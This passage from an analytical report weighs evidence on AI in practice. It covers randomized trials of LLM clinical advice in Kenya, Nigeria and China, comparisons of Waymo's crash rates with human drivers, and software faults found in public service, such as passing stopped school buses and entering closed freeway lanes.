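The physicians who had met the patients were less impressed. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the share was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary laboratory tests for malaria but more for urinary infections and anemia, and they missed about as many real cases as before.

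Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, using only the written notes. The share of plans they rated as having errors fell by 15.8 percentage points after the AI's feedback. When on-site physicians rated the plans for the same patients, the drop was only 3.6 points, which was not significant.

Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics saw more value in the extra treatment the model recommended for them than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, but the on-site physicians may have known better which patients would keep taking the pills. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell which group was right. They also can't settle how large the gap is in general from only 59 patients, who were chosen because their plans looked especially harmful or changed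 a lot.

Still, the Nigerian result is a good reason not to treat the Kenyan odds ratios of about 1.7 as a measure of better care. The Kenyan panel also worked from written records, so it too may have given credit for fuller notes or for an added step in the plan that made little difference to the patient.

### Trials that stop before the patient's health

Most other randomized trials of AI help for clinicians don't follow patients long enough to show whether they got better. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger ones, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The trial randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot called PreA alone before their appointment, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. PreA asked patients about their symptoms and wrote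 a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

Appointments were 28.7% shorter for patients who used PreA alone, at 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's reports than the control group's, which reduced their saving to roughly a minute per patient. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, more than the appointment time they saved.

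Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care and the control group's reports 1.73, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that almost any structured report would be more useful than that. Patients also rated communication as easier with PreA, but they knew whether they had used it. Basu considers the time saved the most robust result and objects that the trial did not measure diagnostic accuracy, repeat visits or adverse events.

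Tao and colleagues checked whether PreA changed what the specialists wrote. A computer program could tell the two groups' notes apart little better than chance, which the researchers take as evidence that the doctors were not just copying the chatbot's diagnoses. Because the decisions recorded in the notes hardly changed, it is also less likely that PreA directly improved diagnosis or treatment. If PreA improves health, it may do so by letting specialists see more people. Participating doctors saw about 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues, though this comparison was not randomized.

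Other trials don't involve live patients. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five written cases with either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. Each case was based on a real patient and revealed information in stages. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), an announcement from the Boston hospital where some of the researchers work, reports that the physicians with GPT-4 spent more time on the cases and made safer decisions. The group's earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), found no significant improvement in diagnosis.

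These trials help show whether clinicians can make better decisions with a model. The Kenyan trial is still the best evidence here on what happens to patients afterwards, so we should ask why its clear gains in the notes did not produce a clear gain in health.

### Why patients may not have done measurably better

Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, noted in the University of Birmingham announcement. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, and the researchers had excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment at the start.

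The earlier study helps to show that few treatment errors in this setting lead to treatment failure within two weeks. Physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of its visits without AI, while only 2.0% of patients without AI in the randomized trial had a treatment failure. Even if errors had caused all of those failures, only about one error in 28 would have led to one. The two studies used different visits and different reviewers, but the gap is too large for those differences to matter much.

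This comparison also complicates another explanation that Agweyu and colleagues suggest, that care at Penda was already good. The company audits its clinicians' work and gives them regular feedback, so AI may have had less to improve than at an ordinary public clinic. But reviewers faulted more than half of the treatment plans, so by their standards there was still plenty of room for improvement. If care was still good enough for nearly everyone to recover, many of the errors were probably minor, and removing them would not help patients much.

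Clinicians did not always act on warnings, which probably reduced the benefit too. In the earlier study, managers coached clinicians on unresolved red warnings, but the randomized trial added no such encouragement. Still, following more of the advice would help only if it was useful as well as safe. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses AI Consult, told NPR that its recommendations were helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong. In Nigeria, the model's suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to make a health worker's plan less like the physician's as more like it, and health workers were only slightly better than chance at identifying which suggestions helped.

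Encouraging clinicians to trust the AI more can also increase the harm from bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on clinical questions. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct recommendations 77% of the time instead of 34%, but resisted incorrect ones only 35% of the time instead of 92%.

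Harm from bad advice may have offset the benefits in Kenya. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of the version that Penda used in mid-2024, found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of these appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 visits, the clinician's revisions removed a risk that was in the original notes. Those figures suggest that harms and benefits were fairly closely balanced. The later version may be better, since the randomized trial's panel rated only 4.2% of the advice behind red warnings as unsafe or inappropriate.

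The comparison group may also have benefited from AI. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably also learned from the software before losing access to it, because Penda had used an AI tool across its clinics in 2024 and the earlier study ended only four days before the trial began. Either effect would make the groups more alike and lead the trial to understate any benefit.

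Two weeks of follow-up would miss many of the benefits of a better diagnosis. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. After AI Consult displayed a warning about his heart rate, she listened to his heart and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If Njeri had missed the defect, the cold would probably still have cleared up within 14 days, and the visit would have looked like a success.

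It is less clear that longer follow-up would have changed the trial's overall result. Treatment for high blood pressure can take years to prevent a stroke, but clinicians with AI did not diagnose or treat more high blood pressure than those without it, so waiting longer would not reveal a benefit there. It might reveal a benefit from rarer discoveries, such as the boy's heart defect, if there were enough of them.

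Trials of general AI advice that copy earlier trials seem to have trouble detecting a benefit to patients, because the expected effect is small and many patients would recover anyway.

These factors make even a real benefit hard to see, and together they explain the Kenyan result better than any of the alternatives. There is also fairly strong evidence that clinicians failed to follow good advice, but nobody has shown that following it would have changed patients' outcomes.

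### What would tell the explanations apart

Repeating the trial with more patients would narrow the confidence interval without showing why the effect was small. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on hospitalization or death would take more than 100,000 patients. Smaller studies could test individual explanations.

| Explanation | A study that could test it | Result that would support it |
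|---|---|---|
| Most patients recover anyway | Enroll patients at higher risk, such as young infants with a fever | AI prevents more failures per 1,000 patients than in the first trial |
| Clinicians did not act on good advice | Give all clinicians AI and randomly assign half to coaching on its warnings | Patients of the coached clinicians do better |
| Notes improved more than care | Have a second clinician examine the same patients, as in Nigeria | The second clinician sees less improvement than reviewers of the notes |
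| Care was already good | Run the trial in clinics without regular audits and feedback | AI has a larger effect there |
| Follow-up was too short | Follow patients with long-term conditions for a year or more | The groups separate after the first two weeks |
| The trial was too small | Combine the results of several similar trials | The combined interval excludes 1 |

Researchers could also choose process outcomes that already have a proven link to health. Earlier drug trials have shown that lowering high blood pressure prevents strokes, so researchers testing a tool that brought more patients' blood pressure under control would not have to prove that link again. No comparable evidence links a panel's opinion of a clinical note to patients' health.

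## Can crash rates show that driverless taxis are safe?

Researchers can count driverless taxis' crashes rather than infer safety from the quality of the cars' decisions, but they still need a fair comparison with human drivers. A trial can randomly assign clinicians to use AI, but nobody randomly assigns car trips to robotaxis or human drivers. Researchers instead estimate how often people crash on similar streets. Much of the argument about robotaxi safety is about how to calculate this human baseline.

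### Building the comparison

The calculation uses the number of crashes and miles driven for both driverless cars and human drivers. The ratio of the two crash rates shows which group crashes more often per mile.

Data on driverless crashes come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo publishes its own driverless miles by city. For human drivers, researchers take crashes from state police records and miles from government traffic estimates, then keep only the cities, years and types of road where the driverless cars operated. For example, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways between 2021 and 2024, so a comparison for those years must exclude freeways from the human figures.

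Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers can mislead if they count crashed vehicles for robotaxis but crashes for human drivers. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and collides with another car has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous next to a rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The studies below count crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers, whoever was at fault.

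### Waymo's own figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Its authors work for Waymo, and it appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They sorted crashes into 11 types and compared Waymo's rates with a human baseline on three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death. Waymo's rate was significantly lower on all three.

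The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these collisions that caused injuries (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer that set off airbags (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

Waymo has continued the count on its safety page, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Nearly four fifths of those miles came after the peer-reviewed study ended.

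| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but the 95% figure could still change. Waymo uses police reports to confirm that an injury was serious, and it lists a case as unknown if it hasn't obtained the report in time.

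The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, against 404 expected of human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93 expected. But it had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169 expected, and these made up almost half of all its injury crashes. A robotaxi can reliably stop at a red light but has much less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

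### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from outside the company for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers started with 1,692 records from NHTSA, which covered only 977 separate incidents because companies had often filed several reports on one crash. They removed about a quarter of the incidents because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or nothing resembling a crash had happened (for instance, a parking gate had come down on the car). That left 736 crashes with the automation engaged.

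Most of the 736 crashes were too minor for a person to have reported to the police. The three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22% of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of them driverless.

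Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers had 901,525 crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

That result depends heavily on the decision about which crashes to count, as the study's own figures show.

| Waymo's driverless crashes | Number | Per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for human drivers |
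|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes left after the first round of removals | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Answered "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Answered "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Comparing raw crash reports per mile is unfair to Waymo because the robotaxi count includes scratches that human drivers never report. By that measure, Waymo appears to crash nearly twice as often as people do.

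The judgments are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo would match the human rate with about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have to have wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 they left out. They also checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the reports, which appeared for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those rejected. If the same 16% applies to Waymo's driverless cars, adding back every rejected crash with police involvement would still leave Waymo's rate about 44% below the human one.

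The researchers thought the Waymo car was the main contributor to 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly to another 5. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the Waymo was hit from behind 13 times and hit the vehicle in front twice.

### Differences between cities

| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
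| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

In Austin, Waymo had 2 crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. One crash more or fewer would have put Waymo 55% above the human rate or 48% below it, so the Austin figure is almost worthless as evidence either way. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city, and by its own count, its rate of injury crashes there is 84% below the baseline.

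Waymo and human drivers also split their miles differently among the four cities. A similar imbalance made the raw and adjusted results disagree in the Kenyan trial, but here it makes little difference. If people had split their miles among the cities as Waymo did, they would have had about 192 crashes in 50 million miles, and Waymo's 64 would be 67% fewer instead of 68%.

San Francisco is more puzzling because the two sets of researchers disagree so much about how often human drivers there have injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the rate at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo adjusts its figure for unreported crashes, but that raises it by less than half. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to geography. The IIHS figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo starts from the county's crash rate and gives more weight to the parts of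 the city where its cars drive most.

Waymo's method is better in principle because taxis spend their time on busy streets. It also produces a more favorable result for the company, an injury crash rate 90% below the baseline in San Francisco, compared with 76% in the IIHS study. Even with the least favorable figures from each, Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47% lower than the IIHS baseline of 1.27.

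### Which way the errors point

NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't report 60% or more of property damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Ignoring these crashes makes human drivers look safer than they are, which biases the comparison against robotaxis. The IIHS researchers dealt with this by removing minor robotaxi crashes. Waymo instead raises the human injury crash rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, although the true share may differ from city to city. Without this adjustment, the human baseline of 3.77 would fall to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%.

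Measuring crashes by repair bills also makes robotaxis look less safe, because their sensors are expensive. A bump that would barely mark an ordinary bumper can break a sensor and disable the car, so the damage passes the reporting threshold and the car may need a tow. The IIHS researchers therefore looked at how hard the impact was and why a car was towed, rather than using a simple cost limit.

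Easier routes would lower Waymo's crash rate, but it is hard to tell whether its routes are easier than human drivers'. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes tend to injure fewer people. But dense city streets usually have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. It was also dark in 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of human drivers', which suggests that Waymo does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are generally higher. Neither study could adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures don't record it.

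Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate in the IIHS study, but some of that difference comes from empty seats rather than better driving. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles, so there were fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer people at risk is arguably a public benefit, but that robotaxis could cancel it out by adding traffic.

Software updates could raise or lower the crash rate, but Waymo's total combines the records of many versions and can hide a bad update. If an update had doubled the crash rate for the last 5 million of the 50 million miles, the crash count would have risen from 64 to about 70, and Waymo would still have looked 65% safer than human drivers. Earlier studies make it less likely that the overall advantage came from one unusually safe version. In 2017, two of the IIHS researchers estimated that the Google project that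 became Waymo had a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers. In 2024, Waymo's staff estimated that the company's rate was 55% lower.

The uncorrected errors don't all favor Waymo, and none looks large enough to erase a gap of about two thirds. But the two main studies are less independent than they may appear, because both rely on crash reports that Waymo filed and miles that Waymo counted. Two of the IIHS researchers also helped Waymo's staff write a checklist for studies of this kind. That doesn't make the results wrong, but an audit of Waymo's mileage would be a stronger check than another analysis of the same data.

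### Companies that don't publish their miles

The IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes as the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. They counted 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars, but couldn't convert that count to a rate without Cruise's mileage. It would be about 8 crashes per million miles, twice the human rate, if the cars had driven 5 million miles, but about 2 per million, half the human rate, if they had driven 20 million.

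The mileage total Tesla has released does not allow a comparison with human drivers. During an earnings call in July 2026, its head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human rate in the IIHS study, 380,000 miles would produce about 1.5 police-reportable crashes, so an average human driver would have about a one in five chance of covering that distance without any. The federal rules under which Tesla has reported crashes also have no "notable" category. The same month, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four more of Tesla's reports to NHTSA, including one classed as a collision involving a remote operator.

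Tesla's newer Cybercab was in eight crashes in the two months after its robotaxi service began, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The Turkish technology site Webtekno reports that four of the eight happened during driverless taxi service, at no more than about 8 kilometers per hour (5 mph). The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver on board. Four low-speed crashes could be a poor record or a good one, depending on how far the cars had driven.

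Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's newsletter, argues that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its miles. That may be true, but testing it properly would take driverless miles for the same months and cities as the crashes. (NHTSA is also investigating whether the Cybercab meets federal vehicle standards, Techdirt reported in September, which is a separate matter from how often it crashes.)

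Even less is known about Zoox, which Amazon owns. The IIHS data include 53 Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024. The researchers judged 10 of them police-reportable and classed none of those 10 as driverless. In July 2026, Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). An exemption lets a company operate a vehicle that doesn't meet every federal design standard. It is not a finding that the vehicle crashes less often than human drivers do. Without Zoox's driverless mileage, nobody outside the company can work out whether it does.

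### What federal rules require

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies with automated vehicles to report crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current version. A company has five days to report a driverless car's crash if anyone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, the automated car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved.

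Before the $1,000 threshold took effect in June 2025, companies had to report any contact that caused damage. A fall in reports since then may therefore reflect the new rule instead of better driving. The change could also slightly lower Waymo's reported injury rate. Waymo says companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, but NHTSA's list refers to people taken to the hospital. If someone bumps a stopped robotaxi, causing $500 of damage and giving a passenger a sore neck, the rules as NHTSA describes them don't seem to require a report. Airbag deployments avoid this problem, and Waymo's advantage on those is also 82%.

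In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to make every company report its monthly miles by location, and to keep one clean record for each crash. NHTSA declined in May. It said the order was an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It also said it could ask for a company's mileage during an investigation.

Collecting crash reports without mileage is a reasonable way to look for defects, since one alarming crash can justify an investigation. But it leaves the public unable to compare companies, and researchers have to read crash descriptions by hand. Teoh and colleagues read fewer than 1,000 descriptions covering three and a half years, and they call their own method unsustainable. NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems.

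NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, and it had earlier said that it might then require companies to report fleet sizes and miles, according to *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*, a note by the law firm Honigman. As of May 2026, it had not published a proposal. In June, it withdrew a separate proposal for a program on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

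### What an average can hide

The crash rates are strong evidence that Waymo's fleet crashed less often than human drivers in the cities and years studied. They don't show that another company's cars are as good, or that Waymo's will do as well in a new city. A fleet can also crash less often than people without being safe, because the human average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo's engineers also compare their software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, which is a harder test. They can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

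Fatal crashes are too rare for 50 million miles of driving to show much about whether driverless taxis are less deadly than human drivers. The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over that distance, but human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 on average. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes.

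A crash rate is least useful for detecting a rare situation that the car handles badly but that hasn't yet caused a crash. Suppose a car meets such a situation once every 100,000 miles and makes a mistake every time, and one mistake in 1,000 causes a crash. Over 50 million miles, the fleet would make 500 mistakes, with a 61% chance that none caused a crash. Even one crash would raise Waymo's rate only from 1.28 to 1.30 per million miles, whether it dented a door or killed a child. If the fleet then drove ten times as far with the same fault, it would make 5,000 mistakes and cause about five crashes.

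Waymo's cars have had faults of this kind, including repeated failures to stop for school buses. In 2026, the company recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Federal crash reports can miss such mistakes because they cover only collisions, and NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses.

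NHTSA intends to set standards for how driverless cars behave, with repeatable tests of specific skills. Claims Journal reports that the agency wants to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends. Such a test could put a car in front of a stopped school bus 500 times without waiting for it to drive 50 million miles.

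## Does public service find faults that earlier tests missed, and do the fixes work?

US drivers generally have to stop for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. The company's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but much of the problem came from a software version only a few weeks old. Waymo repaired the software, but more violations followed.

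### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a school bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and continued along the other side past the bus's extended stop sign. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station aired video that month of a Waymo going around a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

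Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a company describes a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. This feature caused no problem with school buses until a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

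A car could pass separate tests of two sensible rules, stopping for school buses and keeping out of their way. To find the fault, a tester would have had to create a situation where the rules conflicted and keep watching after the car stopped.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while looking into a rise in such events. On October 30, a company safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. After what Waymo describes as successful validation, it updated the cars between November 5 and November 17. It decided on a formal recall on December 2 and filed it on December 10, covering 3,067 vehicles. (A software recall doesn't require the cars to leave the road, and these already had the update.)

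Meanwhile, Austin's school district had documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were getting on and off buses. In an email of November 24, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to stop driving at those times because it considered its fixes sufficient. Waymo said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school*.

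### Violations after the fix

At least five of the Austin violations came after Waymo said it had issued an update, and the district reported another on December 1, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, which draws on Reuters. Some of the five may have involved cars not yet updated, since installation took 12 days. That delay can't explain the violations in December and January. By late January, the district's count had reached about two dozen.

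On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall remedy was adequate and can lead to a wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports, citing the agency's filing, that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025. The total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

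The fix may have helped even though most of the violations came after it, because the period after it was much longer. If there were 10 violations in the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November 2025 and 20 in the roughly 36 school weeks since, two thirds would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have halved. Even so, 20 violations would be a poor result for a fix that Waymo had called sufficient.

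The later violations may also have had other causes. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations the Austin district had documented. Either some of the 19 did not lead to citations, or the cars had more than one fault in how they handled school buses.

Waymo's claim about citations is encouraging but limited. The period since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Cameras on Austin's school buses record violations automatically, but Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depended on people witnessing them. A city without bus cameras could therefore have many violations without issuing any citations.

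It is also hard to check whether Waymo is better than human drivers here. Austin's school district has reported thousands of violations in a school year, most of them by people, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). But people also drive far more of Austin's cars. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, roughly estimates that Waymo's violation rate was perhaps ten times the human rate. A proper comparison requires the number of stopped school buses that each group met. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for its number, but even the agency's count of violations is still not public.

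### A wrong answer from remote assistance

One of the later violations had little to do with the fault that Waymo described in its recall. It involved remote assistance, the staff at a distance who answer a driverless car's questions when it is unsure. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, pieced together the events of January 12, 2026, mainly from video. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

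1. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out.
2. An eastbound Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
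5. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo.
6. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind did the same.

There was no crash. The NTSB has not determined the cause of the incident, so School Bus Fleet's headline overstates the agency's position by saying it blamed human error. The worker's answer was wrong, but investigators have not yet explained why. The worker might have had a poor view, misread the flashing lights or drawn the wrong conclusion from all the vehicles driving past.

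A test of the driving software alone would probably have counted this as a success until the last step. The car stopped, asked for help and acted on the reply. In a simulator, engineers have to supply that reply, and if it is correct, the car waits for the bus. To find the problem, they would have to include real remote staff, with the same video, wording and time pressure as on an ordinary morning.

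A small error rate among the staff can still matter. Suppose a car asks for help at one stopped bus in 20, and the staff answer wrongly one time in 100. Even with faultless software, the car would pass one stopped bus in every 2,000. Better staff training would make this rarer, but so would a design that prevents one wrong answer from sending the car past a bus it has already stopped for. The car could ask a second person, or wait until its cameras showed the stop arms folding in.

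In its letter of December 3, 2025, nearly six weeks before this event, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. California has since introduced training requirements for remote assistants, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

### A blackout, closed lanes and police hand signals

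In December 2025, a major power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*. Testing one car can miss problems that appear when a whole fleet is running. A car that hesitates at a dark traffic light delays a few people, but hundreds hesitating at once can block streets that fire engines need. If the cars also send requests for help, these arrive together, and a team large enough for a normal day may fall behind. Crash rates don't include this kind of failure, but California's new rules require companies to report cars that become immobilized.

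Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes is a clearer case of a fault returning after repairs. The first two rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The other rows draw on Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and AiSeek's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026).

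| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began returning to freeways on June 25 |
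| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents involved closed lanes | Released another update on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three more incidents involved closed lanes | Stopped freeway service across the country, after California had banned it there, and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. The three cars involved on November 9 may not yet have had the update released three days earlier, so they are weak evidence about whether it worked. The eight incidents before that update are better evidence about the June repair, because Waymo had finished installing it by June 29.

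The closures differed, which may help explain why the repairs didn't work. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognize signs at the ramps, while in the Bay Area they drove between cones in the neighboring lane. Waymo said the software in the Bay Area cases either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. As with the school buses, a rule sensible by itself could lead the car to break a more important one.

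California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless service from freeways on November 11, after three cars had entered an active closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers weave across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

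Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that situations like the traffic break are hard for robotaxis because driving is partly social. No ordinary road sign covers a patrol car swerving from lane to lane, but most people work out that they shouldn't overtake it.

The explanation works less well for Waymo's second November recall, which Hogan also attributes to the social side of driving. This recall covers the same 4,488 vehicles and concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. The cars responded to an officer's signal to stop but might not stay stopped, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). The fault affected software from before September 17, 2026, and Waymo had a fix in place before it filed the recall. It resembles the school bus fault of autumn 2025, since a test that ended once the car had stopped would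 have missed both. Keeping the officer's hand up for another minute in the test might have caught this one.

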